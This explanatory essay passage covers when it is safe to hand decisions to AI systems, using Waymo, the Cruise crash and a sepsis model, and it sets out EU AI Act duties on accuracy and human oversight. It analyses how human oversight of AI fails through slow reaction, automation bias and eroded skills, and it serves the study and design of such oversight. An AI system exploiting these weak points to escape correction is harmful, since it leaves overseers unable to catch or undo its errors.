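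Stating a system's scope narrows the claim that the person delegating to it has to verify. A claim about "adults with pneumonia, in hospitals with a working intensive care unit" is much easier to test than one about "patients". A scope works best when staff can check each condition from information they already have. If it excludes something nobody can see at the time, such as a person under the car when it moves, the system may leave its scope without anyone noticing.

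A delegator can also extend a system's authority in stages, starting with a silent trial, in which it makes recommendations that nobody follows, and then moving to supervised use. The four health systems in the sepsis study ran Epic's old model silently after they had switched to the new one. A short trial may include few or no novel cases. If one case in 100 is novel, a trial of 500 cases will contain about five of them. If one in 1,000 is novel, there is a 61% chance that the trial will contain none. Small trials can also miss problems that appear only when a system is used more widely. Waymo had set up its confirmation requests when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

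Some decisions can be undone. A hospital that sends a patient home can call her back the next day, but a doctor who gives the last ventilator to someone else may have no second chance. In the example, if people could undo just over three quarters of the harm from errors in novel cases, the harm from each such error would fall from 20 to less than 5, and the system alone would do no more damage than the human. Someone would have to discover the error in time, but nobody would need to have predicted how the system would fail, so reversibility helps even in cases that no test foresaw.

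### Do people do better in novel cases?

The example assumes that the human is wrong in 20% of novel cases and the system in 60%. This is plausible for many jobs, because people can use knowledge from outside the task. A doctor can ask the patient another question or phone a colleague, and a driver knows that a woman who has vanished in front of the car may be underneath it. But some of this advantage comes more from information than from understanding. Once Waymo's cars receive data about power cuts, they no longer have to ask a person whether a power cut is the reason a traffic light is dark.

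The person overseeing a system may not have time to use this advantage. At the 7.7 miles per hour that Exponent reported for the Cruise car, travelling 20 feet takes about two seconds, or somewhat longer from a standing start. According to an interviewer's notes cited in the Quinn Emanuel report, one member of Cruise's remote staff saw the car when it "was already pulling over to the side", by which point a person can report a mistake but can't prevent it.

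An overseer may also trust the system too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Suppose the system in the example suggests an answer with each novel case it hands over, and the human adopts that answer half the time. Her error rate in these cases then rises from 20% to 40%, and the average damage rises from 0.066 to 0.098, above the 0.070 for a human working alone. With these figures, adopting the answer in 6% of the cases she receives is enough to cancel the benefit of handing over. One remedy is for the system to hand over the case without an answer, so that she has to form her own view first.

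Delegation may also weaken the overseer's skills. The 20% figure is for a person who decides every case. Someone who sees only the difficult cases gets less practice and has fewer ordinary cases to compare them with. False alarms make this worse, because a nurse who has checked 50 sepsis alarms and found one patient with sepsis has reason to hurry through the next.

This doesn't mean a system should decide novel cases alone, but its developers cannot assume that a person working with it will be as accurate as that person working alone. Anyone who relies on human oversight has to measure how accurate the person and the system are together on cases where the system is wrong.

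### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its environment. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, guidance from a German research institute, suggests evidence such as documented error rates and limits, and reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions.

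Human oversight comes under Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the amended text, under which providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be in a position to

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
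- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing and border control.

Neither article requires a system to have causal understanding or to recognise that a case is novel. Article 14 gives people the task of detecting anomalies and requires the provider to equip them for it. It covers the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so it is unclear how much a provider must do about situations nobody foresaw. A strict reading of "resilient" in Article 15 could include tests under altered conditions, but the text lists none.

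The duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws. These dates come from a July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explains that technical standards and the national bodies responsible for checking compliance were behind schedule. Machinery will follow a separate route, in which the Commission must write the same requirements into the EU's machinery regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

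Human oversight may be harder to enforce than a declared accuracy figure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers what would count as effective oversight and how an authority could test for it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* notes that a duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of that bias. For example, a provider's manual could warn nurses about over-reliance while the hospital left them with too many alarms to check.
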